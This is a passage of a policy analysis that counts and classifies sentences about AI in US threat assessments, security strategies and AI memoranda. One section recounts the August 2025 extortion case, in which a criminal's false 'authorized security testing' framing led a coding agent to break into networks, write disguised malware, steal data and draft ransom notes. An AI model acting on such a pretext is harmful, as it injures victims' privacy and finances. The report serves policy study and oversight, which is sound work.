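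The number of sentences about AI in ODNI's annual threat assessment fell from 20 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, mostly because the report was shorter. The 2024 report has 36 pages from the foreword to the end and the 2025 report has 27, so both have slightly more than one AI sentence for every two pages. "Race" sentences rose from 20 percent of the AI total to 36 percent, but their number only rose from four to five.

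One coder assigned these labels and nobody has checked them independently, so small differences between columns mean little. The count also depends on what qualifies as a sentence about AI. It leaves out Clapper's mention of autonomous vehicles in a paragraph on connected devices, and a 2024 sentence that describes Chinese forces handling information at "machine speed" without naming AI.

### Three explanations for the change

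The change of administration is the obvious explanation for the differences between the 2024 and 2025 reports. Trump took office in January 2025, and the new report led with cartels and migration, which were his priorities. In *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), the law firm Steptoe described the report as narrower in scope and reordered to put criminals first. ODNI also left out a sentence, used by Clapper and in the 2024 edition, saying that the order of topics did not necessarily indicate their importance.

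But party politics does not explain the larger change, the shift away from discussing AI risks that involve no enemy. Clapper and Haines both served Democratic presidents, yet Clapper warned about weaknesses in AI systems in the 2016 report and Haines did not in the 2024 report. Coats, who served Trump, was still writing about labor markets and slow regulation, probably in 2018.

The new format better explains what ODNI dropped in 2025. ODNI stated in the foreword that it would set out threats "by actor or perpetrator", which leaves no natural place for a danger without a perpetrator. The treatment of disease changed in a similar way. In 2024, ODNI had a section on health security that covered weak health systems, deforestation and outbreaks of bird flu, cholera and Ebola. In 2025, the main discussion of disease was under China, and dealt largely with the origins of COVID-19 and China's refusal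 to cooperate in investigating them. ODNI did not single out AI, since other dangers without a perpetrator also lost space.

ODNI could still have kept some of the dropped material in the 2025 format. AI-written viruses would have fitted in the chapter on criminals, which discusses ransomware, and AI-designed chemical weapons could have gone under terrorism. The format also left room for American weaknesses if ODNI linked them to an attacker. The 2025 report describes criminals preying on "inadequately defended" American hospitals and city governments, and ODNI could have described the deception of American AI systems similarly. The format is not really a separate explanation from the change of administration, since the new administration's officials issued the report in that form. It also cannot explain the difference between the 2016 and 2024 reports, which both had a section on technology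 in general.

Changes in the technology explain most of what was new in the assessments. In 2016, propagandists were not yet using large language models or convincing AI-generated news anchors, and Russia had not yet tried using AI against drones in Ukraine, so ODNI could not have reported these uses.

Changes in technology, however, are a poor explanation for why Clapper's concerns disappeared from the assessments. In 2024, people could still fool AI systems, the systems still behaved in ways their developers had not expected, and far more companies and agencies relied on them than in 2016, so these concerns had become more relevant. Clapper also mentioned general AI, which he thought might be decades away. ODNI did not mention it in 2024 or 2025, when leading American companies were openly trying to build it.

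None of the three explanations accounts for why Clapper's warnings were gone by 2024. The uncounted editions could narrow down the cause. If the warnings disappeared in 2017 or 2018, the most likely reasons are a new director and growing concern about China. If they lasted until 2022 and disappeared in 2023 or 2024, it is more likely that generative AI took up the report's limited space for technology.

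## The 2026 threat assessment and the director's testimony

ODNI's March 2026 threat assessment contains 21 sentences about AI. None describes a rival using AI against the United States, and one to three, depending on how doubtful cases are coded, concern harm that AI could do without an enemy's involvement. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, was more explicit when she presented the assessment to Congress, warning that machines might act against Americans on their own.

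ODNI also gave AI a prominent position. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists the report's three parts as the homeland, technological challenges, and "diverse threat vectors". AI comes first in the second part, before quantum computing and the later pages on war, space, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

### The AI subsection, sentence by sentence

The subsection on AI fills about a page and has 15 sentences. The table summarizes each one and gives its label.

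| | What ODNI wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a defining technology that lets machines simulate human learning, creativity and autonomy | Neutral |
| 2 | Generative AI has attracted worldwide interest | Neutral |
| 3 | It is essential that humans keep control of "the machines" and of how AI is used | Hazard |
| 4 | Leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage | Race |
| 5 | Other powers' progress challenges US economic and security advantages | Race |
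| 6 | AI's impact on every industry will grow | Neutral |
| 7 | Combatants in recent conflicts have used AI for targeting and faster decisions | Neutral |
| 8 | AI could help with weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles | Neutral |
| 9 | AI helps intelligence analysts make sense of huge datasets | American instrument |
| 10 | These uses carry risks, and careful engineering must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment | Hazard |
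| 11 | The most advanced AI research depends on advanced chips | Neutral |
| 12 | Making such chips at home is a priority for the United States, China and others | Race |
| 13 | The US lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries | Race |
| 14 | China is the most capable competitor and aims to lead by 2030 | Race |
| 15 | China is spreading AI at scale, using its talent, data, state funding and partnerships | Race |

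That makes six race sentences, two hazards, one American instrument and six neutral descriptions. Several could reasonably go elsewhere:

- **Sentence 3** states a safeguard and leaves the harm implied. A coder who applied the strict rule literally would label it neutral, with "safeguard" beside it. It counts as a hazard here because losing control of a machine is itself the harm, but the safer figure for the subsection is "one or two".
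- **Sentences 7 and 8** describe military uses that could hurt Americans if an enemy adopted them. ODNI did not say who the users were or that they were hostile, so both are neutral.
- **Sentence 9** doesn't give the analysts' nationality. An American intelligence report presumably means American analysts.
- **Sentences 12 and 15** describe competition without saying that the United States must win it. Sentence 12 doesn't name AI either, although it follows directly from the sentence on AI chips. A stricter coder would find four race sentences instead of six.

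### Whose machines?

ODNI did not say whose AI systems it meant in either sentence about hazards, so the builder is "unstated" for both. Neither, one or both of the hazards in the subsection may therefore come from the United States' own systems.

ODNI probably had American systems at least partly in mind in sentence 10, though it may have been describing good practice for everyone. The remedy there is careful engineering before deployment, which American officials can insist on only for systems that Americans build or buy. The "applications" in question also include the analysts' tools from sentence 9, which are probably American.

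Neither sentence explains how control might be lost. "AI autonomy" could mean a drone that picks the wrong target, or software that pursues a goal nobody gave it, and only the second would be misalignment. ODNI gave no example, probability or date. It wanted the engineering done before these applications spread, but three sentences earlier it had written that AI was already influencing targeting in war.

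Sentence 3, with its phrase "It is essential to make sure", is closer to advice than to an assessment. Analysts by convention avoid giving such advice, and ODNI did not say who should follow it.

### The section's opening and the other pages

ODNI introduced technological challenges in four sentences before the AI subsection. The first is about emerging technologies in general, and the other three cover AI and quantum computing together. One of these puts the two technologies at the center of a race for leadership, one neutrally predicts broad new capabilities, and one says they create new risks to "domestic and national security interests" that need mitigation "from the outset".

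The last of these is a weak example of a hazard. It counts as one because the risks, as described, don't depend on an enemy. But the sentence covers two technologies, and the main danger ODNI then describes for quantum computing is that somebody could break the encryption protecting financial, medical and government data, which would usually involve an enemy. "Domestic" also refers only to where the harm would fall, not to where the system came from. A foreign deepfake aimed at American voters would damage domestic interests too.

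AI appears in only three sentences in the rest of the report:

- In the foreword, ODNI expects AI and quantum computing to have a significant impact on national security (neutral).
- In the military section, it expects drones combined with AI to give many armed forces real-time surveillance and targeting (neutral).
- In the overview of China, it says Beijing is trying to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI (race).

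The count leaves out a sentence about "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine, which doesn't name AI.

| | AI subsection | Section opening | Elsewhere | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| American instrument | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hazard without an enemy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral description | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| **All sentences about AI** | **15** | **3** | **3** | **21** |

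The most surprising figure is the zero for "rival's tool", which was the largest category in both 2024 and 2025. That figure is fairly robust, since applying the label to every sentence about military uses would still give only three, compared with eight in the shorter 2025 report. The "hazard" figure is much less certain and could be anywhere from one to three. As before, one coder assigned these labels, and nobody has checked them independently.

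ODNI described ransomware gangs moving to faster, high-volume attacks and listed disinformation among Russia's tools. It didn't mention AI in either passage, even though both were obvious places to discuss rivals' use of it. The section on weapons of mass destruction didn't mention AI either, but it did warn of accidents with another technology, saying that advances in biotechnology could lead to the "unintentional release of pathogens".

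The new format probably explains much of the change, since ODNI moved most of the material on AI out of the chapters on China and Russia and into a section about the technology. The change does not show that the agencies thought rivals had stopped using AI. Intelligence gathering on the subject also seems to have grown. According to Small Wars Journal's *2026 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe told senators that collection on technology and AI had risen 45 percent, though this source is an AI-generated outline and needs checking against a recording.

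### Gabbard's three versions

Gabbard's opening statement exists in three versions. ODNI (2026) prepared a written text for the Senate Intelligence Committee. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) records what she said to that committee on March 18, and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) records what she said to the House Intelligence Committee the next day.

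| | Written for the Senate | Spoken to the Senate | Spoken to the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may act against Americans' interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wide adoption is risky even if China overtakes the United States | Yes | No | No |
| How she described the risk of wide adoption | "risks" | "serious risks" | "serious risks" |

Gabbard's strongest warning, which is in all three, was that it would be critical for humans to remain in control of how AI is used, and of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people across all domains". The written assessment has nothing so specific. She identified the harm, the people who would suffer it, and the machines as its cause.

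This is closer to a description of misalignment than Clapper's 2016 remark about trading algorithms, but it is still ambiguous. She did not say who would have built the machines. "All domains" is a military expression, usually meaning land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so she may have been thinking of autonomous weapons, including foreign ones. A Chinese drone attacking on its commander's orders would count as a "rival's tool". "Hazard without an enemy" fits her statement better because she said "autonomously" and mentioned no commander.

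Gabbard told both committees that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessments, not her own opinions. The warning is therefore officially the agencies' view, although she did not introduce it in either hearing with "the IC assesses", the phrase she used for many other judgments.

The line about China overtaking the United States appears only in the written text, which states that AI adoption at scale "poses risks" even if China "does completely overtake the U.S." The wording is strange, and the drafter may have meant "does not", in which case the point was that winning the race wouldn't make the United States safe. On either reading, the risk doesn't depend on who is ahead, which is unusual in a document that otherwise treats leadership in AI as an American advantage.

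It is unclear why she dropped it. She also left out other parts of the same text, including a statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment. According to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026), she told Senator Mark Warner that she had skipped portions because "time was running long", and he accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president. Lack of time is a poor explanation for cutting an eight-word clause, particularly as it was missing again the next day. But she kept the main point and strengthened it by adding "serious", so there is little sign that she wanted to play down the risk.

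All three versions of Gabbard's testimony have eight sentences about AI. In each version, four are labelled "rival's tool", two "hazard", one "race" and one "neutral". One of the four "rival's tool" labels is doubtful, because Gabbard mentions "likely threats" on the battlefield without saying whose they are. The other three sentences are about cyber attacks, but the written assessment remarks only in passing that AI could influence cyber operations. Her testimony therefore gives a rather different idea of the AI threat from the report.

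### The August 2025 extortion case

Gabbard gave one real example of AI causing harm. She said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used "an AI tool" to extort money by stealing data from governments, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. She did not name the tool or the attackers.

The tool was almost certainly Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a data-extortion operation against the same four kinds of victim. A cybercriminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in about a month. The operation went roughly as follows:

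1. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with a cover story that this was authorized security testing.
2. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, then helped the criminal break into networks and collect passwords.
3. It wrote malicious software and disguised it as ordinary Microsoft programs.
4. It copied out and sorted the stolen data, which included medical records, bank details and export-controlled defense documents.
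5. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more.

The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware gangs usually do. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take.

The label is still "rival's tool", because the extortion would not have happened without the criminal. But the tool's builder, Anthropic, was American, as was the builder in the invented case of the gang that used a chatbot to shut down a hospital. Anthropic could also provide part of the remedy. It banned the accounts, began developing an automated filter for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. Gabbard's phrase "an AI tool" leaves out both who built the tool and what the company did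 in response.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the operation "China-run" and attributed the claim to Gabbard. This appears to be a mistake, because she named no country in any of the three versions and Anthropic didn't attribute the operation to one either. The only hint of a country in Anthropic's account is a request to communicate in Russian, which appears in a simulated version of the instruction file, but many people outside Russia speak Russian. The mistake may have come from a separate case in the same Anthropic report, in which a Chinese group used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

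The error makes a crime committed with an American product look like an example of Chinese AI power. A reader would then probably favor the wrong response, such as tighter export controls, which would not have stopped this criminal.

### Reactions

Defense One reported that ODNI had treated AI "far more prominently" than in the two previous years. The sentence counts only partly support this. The 2026 report had 21 sentences about AI, up from 14 in 2025 but only one more than in 2024, when the report was about six pages longer. The impression probably came more from AI's position near the front of the report than from the amount of text. Defense One also highlighted the sentence on AI autonomy, which it took to be about warfare.

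Its main criticism was that the report and the hearing had no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. At the equivalent hearing in 2024, a State Department intelligence official had said generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources, and William Burns, then CIA director, had described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers.

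The 2026 report doesn't cover AI's role in election threats largely because ODNI left out foreign threats to elections entirely, for the first time since 2017, as The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment* noted. When Warner asked Gabbard about the omission, she replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats". She gave a similar answer when Senator Angus King asked about climate change, saying that the assessment focused on the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, according to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026). The omission is therefore much better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what analysts thought about deepfakes.

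Montgomery and Yang (2026), analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thought the assessment as a whole understated the threat from America's adversaries. But in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, they praised the technology section for presenting AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". That description doesn't fit the section's treatment of AI, since no sentence there shows an adversary using it. It fits the pages on quantum computing better, and Gabbard's remarks on cyber attacks best.

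In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) saw the report as evidence that the United States now treats technological rivalry as a geopolitical competition, with China as its most prominent competitor. This reading is closer to the text, in which race is the largest category apart from neutral description.

Senators also raised AI risks. According to the Small Wars Journal outline, James Lankford described how AI helps international scammers, which is another hostile use. Ron Wyden raised an own-system hazard and, unlike ODNI and Gabbard, made it clear that he meant systems used by American agencies. After FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys commercially available data, Wyden said that buying Americans' location data without a warrant was especially dangerous now that AI can "comb through massive amounts of private information".

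## AI in national security strategies and defense strategies

Since 2017, presidents have issued three national security strategies, and the Pentagon has issued three defense strategies. None of the six clearly describes a hazard from an American AI system. They mostly present AI as something the United States needs more of. The Pentagon came closest to acknowledging misalignment in a shorter document, its January 2026 AI strategy, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth appears to tell the department to accept the risk.

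### The National Security Strategies of 2017, 2022 and 2025

Trump mentioned AI in at least four sentences of his 2017 National Security Strategy. Two are in a passage on research, where he promised to prioritize AI among other emerging technologies (counted as "race") and noted how fast the field was moving ("neutral"). The other two are in a passage on information and propaganda. He warned that risks to national security would grow as competitors combined personal and commercial data with AI-based analysis, and said that China used AI to rate its citizens' loyalty. Both count as "rival's tool", although the people harmed in the second are Chinese. The warning about data matters most because it is the only one of the four sentences that describes how AI might hurt Americans, and that harm depends on a competitor using AI.

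Biden gave more weight to dangers that no adversary causes, so a natural epidemic could rank alongside a military threat such as the Chinese navy. In his opening letter to the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022), he promised both to outmaneuver competitors and to "tackle shared challenges", meaning problems that affect many countries at once. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that these challenges were not "marginal issues" or "secondary to geopolitics", according to *Biden Emphasizes Climate Change, Pandemics Alongside China in New US Security Strategy* (2022).

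AI was not among the shared challenges. Breaking Defense (2022) listed them as pandemics, climate change, inflation and other economic crises, and Biden's chapter on them covers climate and energy, pandemics and biodefense, food shortages, arms control and terrorism. Terrorism involves an enemy, so the category was not limited to problems without one. But it was broad enough to include AI accidents if Biden had wanted to add them.

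Biden's 2022 strategy mentions AI only briefly, mostly in lists of technologies to invest in. One list, for the armed forces, includes "trusted artificial intelligence". "Trusted" implies that some AI might not deserve trust, but it is closer to a safeguard than to a description of harm, so this strategy doesn't clearly describe a hazard from the country's own AI systems either. This is probably partly because the strategy came out about seven weeks before ChatGPT. Timing can't be the full explanation, though, because Clapper had written about unexpected behavior by algorithms six years earlier. Biden warned of harm without malicious intent two years after the strategy, in NSM-25.

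Trump's second strategy, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), has five sentences about AI:

- Trump wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward" (race).
- He expected cheap energy to help the country keep its advantage in AI (race).
- He called for research to preserve the American lead in military technology, and put AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power" (race).
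- He said he had won the Gulf states' support for "America's superior AI technology" (race).
- He expected investment in the Middle East to spread beyond oil and gas to industries that include AI (neutral).

Trump listed American leadership in AI among five "core, vital national interests", along with keeping a hostile power from dominating the Middle East.

Trump's strategy does not describe any hazard from AI or any rival using it. It discusses propaganda, industrial espionage and threats to American computer networks without linking any of them to AI. It also calls for infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters, a danger that involves no adversary.

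The absence of AI accidents from this document shows that they were not a priority, but it doesn't show that the White House had considered them and found them unimportant. Trump wrote that strategies become "bloated and unfocused" when writers mention everything for fear that an omission will look like "a blind spot or a snub". He was writing about regions and issues in general, but the point applies to AI accidents too.

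### The National Defense Strategies of 2018, 2022 and 2026

Secretary James Mattis's public 2018 defense strategy mentions AI in two sentences, neither of which describes a hazard. One lists AI among the technologies that would help US forces win future wars, which this report classifies as "American instrument". The other promises broad investment in autonomy, AI and machine learning to gain a military advantage, and carries more weight because it points to spending. This report classifies it as "race", though "American instrument" would also be reasonable.

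The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), issued under Secretary Lloyd Austin, mentions AI in four sentences and autonomous systems in a fifth. Four of the five describe these technologies as instruments for the United States to use. The department planned to develop autonomous systems, integrate its data, software and AI work, and recruit AI specialists. It also planned to be a "fast-follower" in "trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy", which means letting companies lead and adopting what they produce.

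The remaining sentence is the most important and the hardest to label. Austin wrote that new applications of AI and several other technologies could change how wars are fought and "disrupt day-to-day U.S. supply chain and logistics operations". He didn't say who would cause the disruption. The paragraph is about weapons and escalation between rival powers, so "rival's tool" is the more natural reading. But a coder who applied the rule literally would remove the enemy and find that the harm could still happen, for example if the Army's own ordering software misjudged demand and sent spare parts to the wrong base. The strategy therefore contains either no own-system hazards or one whose builder is unstated.

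Austin did write elsewhere about dangers that don't come from an enemy. Like Biden before him, he gave climate change and other "transboundary" threats their own passage, and he warned of future biological threats "whether natural or human-made". In the paragraph that mentions AI, he also warned of "inadvertent escalation", in which a conflict grows although neither side wants it to. But he applied this warning to cyberspace and outer space, and made no similar remark about AI.

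The nuclear review, a separate document that Austin published in the same volume as the defense strategy, comes closest to describing a hazard from the United States' own systems. After discussing accidental and unauthorized launches, it commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. One obvious reason for such a rule is that a machine might make a mistake. However, the review never mentions AI, so a search for the term would miss it.

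The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), issued by the Department of War under Pete Hegseth, mentions AI in only one sentence. It promises to rebuild defense production, partly by "adopting new advances in technology, like artificial intelligence", and so treats AI as a tool for the United States. The strategy does not discuss AI in weapons, China's use of AI, or AI failures.

The table gives the labels for three of the strategies and omits the 2022 nuclear and missile reviews. Word counts are approximate, and one coder assigned the labels without an independent check.

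| | 2025 NSS | 2022 NDS | 2026 NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| American instrument | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Hazard without an enemy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral description | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All sentences about AI** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| Approximate length in words | 9,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 |
| AI sentences per 10,000 words | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Trump wrote in 2025 about national leadership, and the two secretaries wrote about equipment and staff, as one would expect from their jobs. All three documents contain far less about AI than the 2026 threat assessment, which has 21 sentences on it.

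### Counting "technology" in the defense strategies

DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026), published a few days after Hegseth's 2026 defense strategy, reported that the word "technology" appears once in the new document. It counted more than 70 references to tech "in some form" in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 in the 2018 one.

The figure for 2022 is misleading because the Pentagon released three documents in one file that year. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases National Defense Strategy, Missile Defense, Nuclear Posture Reviews*, the department had never published all three together before. The defense strategy takes up 23 pages of text, the nuclear review 25 and the missile review 12. Searching the whole file for words containing "tech", including "biotechnology" and "technical", gives 74 hits, which fits DefenseScoop's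 figure, but only 31 are in the defense strategy.

| | Words containing "tech" | Approximate length in words | Hits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 file, all three documents | 74 | 22,000 | 3.4 |
| 2022 defense strategy alone | 31 | 8,500 | 3.6 |
| 2026 defense strategy | 1 | 7,000 | 0.1 |

These are hand counts and could be off by one or two. The fair comparison is 31 mentions in 2022 against 1 in the later document, or about 25 times as many per 1,000 words in 2022. DefenseScoop was right that the subject had almost vanished, though the drop was less than half as large as in its raw numbers.

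The whole 2022 file has nearly the same rate as the strategy alone, because the nuclear and missile reviews use these words about as often. Dividing by length would therefore have corrected most of the error even if nobody had noticed the extra documents. This was partly luck, since the rate for the whole file would have been much too low if the Pentagon had attached a long review of military housing.

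The 2018 strategy's public text is only about eleven pages long, so with more than 20 references, it probably has at least as many per page as the 2022 strategy. Page counts are unreliable for this comparison, though. DefenseScoop counts 34 pages in the 2026 strategy, but the document's page numbers stop at 25, and many of those pages are blank, carry only a title or are partly filled with photographs. The 2026 strategy has slightly more numbered pages than the 2022 strategy but about 1,500 fewer words.

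It is less clear what the absence of the word "technology" means. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, correctly told DefenseScoop that AI appears once, "for factories, not warfighting". She also argued that a strategy that doesn't mention technology "cedes the innovation race", but a word count isn't enough evidence for that. Hegseth discussed missile defense, cyber defense and drones without calling them technology, and he named Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, three times. Two weeks earlier, he had signed a separate strategy on military AI. Someone who read only the defense strategy would wrongly conclude that the Pentagon had lost interest in AI, which it was trying to adopt throughout the department.

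Pettyjohn's underlying worry is still reasonable, because the defense strategy is supposed to set the priorities that guide spending, and a memorandum on one subject doesn't show how AI ranks against ships or munitions.

The CSIS count covers the same strategy but measures different things. Its analysts charted how much of the 2018, 2022 and 2026 strategies went to each major issue, and found a large shift toward the homeland and the Western Hemisphere. They also counted 47 references to President Trump. Such shares only show changes in the topics analysts chose to track, and CSIS gave no figure for AI. Its list of notable omissions includes climate change, diversity and the all-volunteer force, but not technology. DefenseScoop covers defense technology, so it was more likely to notice that gap. The two counts don't conflict, and neither measures what the Pentagon thinks about AI accidents.

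### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) on January 9, 2026. The strategy is six pages long and has a classified annex. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the department issued that day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

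Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects to lead this effort. One, called Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The public text uses the word "race" five times but does not mention China.

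Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

"Alignment" has two possible meanings here. In AI research, "imperfect alignment" would be a mild term for misalignment. In government, "alignment" often means agreement among plans, policies and departments. Hegseth used the word that way elsewhere in the memorandum, when he called his approach "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and told officials to make sure that existing AI guidance "aligns with" his orders. The sentence may therefore just mean that offices should stop waiting for everyone to agree.

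The technical meaning of "alignment" seems somewhat more likely. The term is common in the AI industry, the memorandum is about AI models, and disagreement between offices would be an odd risk to put on the same scale as losing a race. If the technical reading is right, the sentence describes an own-system hazard, because the department would be running the systems. If "alignment" means agreement between offices, the sentence belongs under "race". The technical reading would also make this the plainest reference to misalignment in any of the strategies covered here, though Hegseth made it to argue that the risk was worth taking. A count of hazard sentences would include this one without showing that he was arguing for accepting the risk.

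#### The case for speed

The best argument for Hegseth's judgment is that nobody knows how to build a perfectly aligned model, so if the Pentagon waited for one, it would wait indefinitely while less cautious rivals went ahead. People might also die during the delay. If an AI system could spot incoming drones sooner than a tired operator, it might save lives every month it was in use, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

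Using a system is also one of the best ways to find its faults, because engineers in a laboratory can't foresee everything that soldiers will do with it. Hegseth wanted troops to try AI tools and send back comments "within days not years", and wrote that failure "accelerates learning". Newer models may also be more dependable, as Hegseth claimed, in which case slow approval would leave troops with worse ones.

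His order also has limits. The monthly board he created to remove barriers can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so any testing that Congress has required must continue. Much of the work is also low-risk, such as summarizing meetings, where a poor draft does little damage.

#### The objections

The most serious objection is that Hegseth applied a single ranking of the two risks to the whole department. Errors by an agent that helps select targets have very different consequences from errors by a tool that summarizes meetings, and some targeting errors can't be undone. He offered no evidence for the ranking and did not say how much misalignment would be too much.

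The comparison is also slightly off, because officials usually choose between using a system now and testing it for another month, and rarely between using it now and waiting until it is perfect. The right choice depends on how much harm the extra month would prevent and what would be lost by waiting. For example, a hypothetical supply depot could save 200 hours of staff time by adopting a forecasting model a month early. If the model has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would waste 10,000 hours, and a month of testing would find it, testing saves 500 hours on average, so the depot should wait. If the chance is 1 percent, testing saves only 100 hours on average, and the depot should go ahead. Officials need test results to know which case they are in.

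Hegseth made those results harder to get by listing "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. In his speech, he said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Cutting duplicate paperwork would be harmless, but if offices cut the tests themselves, they won't know how imperfect the alignment is and can't judge whether the risk is acceptable.

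According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the department will judge success by the rate of adoption and "not by reliability or performance". This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered a measure of "mission impact", which should capture some aspects of performance. But Inkstick is right about reliability. Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed, cycle time and usage, but none on errors or accidents, and the words "safety" and "reliability" do not appear in the public text.

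This risk grows with scale. If three million people use the same few models and the department replaces them within weeks of each release, a fault in a new version could reach every command at about the same time, and tests of the old version might not reveal it. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which participants made a similar point, that fast growth could spread AI's weaknesses and outpace institutions' ability to govern it. Some also questioned whether leading in technology automatically brings a military advantage. The case for speed depends heavily on that assumption, but commanders gain no lead from a system they don't trust or have to withdraw after an accident.

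Hegseth's judgment is sensible for office software and for tools whose output a person checks before acting on it. It is much weaker for agents involved in strikes, for which he gave the same instruction.

#### What "responsible AI" used to mean

The Pentagon had taken a different approach for most of the previous seven years. The Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) announced an AI strategy in February 2019, the day after a White House executive order on AI. Military ethics and AI safety were among the strategy's main themes.

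A year later Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles, which required the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two deal directly with hazards from the department's own systems. "Reliable" meant that each system should have a clearly defined use and that the department should test it throughout its life. "Governable" meant that engineers should design systems so that people could detect unintended consequences and switch off any system that behaved in ways nobody intended. In 2022 the department published a plan for putting the principles into practice, including through testing.

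Both the 2019 strategy and the 2020 principles came from Trump's first administration, so party politics doesn't explain the contrast with 2026. The older language also lasted into his second term. Air University's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* reports that in 2025, on the same day as a speech by Hegseth, a defense official gave a talk describing what the military needed to "responsibly integrate AI".

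Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" in January 2026 and gave it a new meaning. The section with that name is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", a slogan he reused two weeks later in the defense strategy. It contains two main demands:

- The department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and must have benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days.
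- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, so that a company's own usage policy can't rule out a military application that the law permits.

The first relates somewhat to reliability, since a model that gives false answers is unreliable whatever the reason. The second concerns who decides how the military may use a model. Neither addresses a system that behaves in ways its operators didn't intend, which was the central concern of the "governable" principle.

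Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles. He told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, so officials must decide how much of the older policy conflicts with the new one. An official could reasonably argue, for example, that an off switch doesn't conflict with the memorandum because it doesn't slow anything down. The White House partly returned to the older approach in June, when Trump asked in NSPM-11 for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as summarized in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

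## The 2024 memorandum on AI and its 2026 replacement

President Biden's NSM-25 and President Trump's NSPM-11 both told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly and keep it under control. They differed most over the companies that build it. Biden wanted the government to test commercial models for dangers to the public before their release. Trump dealt mainly with the systems the government itself uses and wanted to stop suppliers from switching them off.

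### NSM-25 and the testing of commercial models

Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In it, the White House set three aims:

- lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI
- use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards
- work with allies and partners on international rules for AI

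The first aim, for the United States to lead in AI that people could trust, addressed both foreign competition and the dangers of AI itself. Biden warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" and that AI could do harm through "deliberate misuse and accidents".

He gave most of the testing to the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The tests were voluntary, so a company had to agree to them. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release and find out whether they could:

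- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the building and deployment of other models with these abilities

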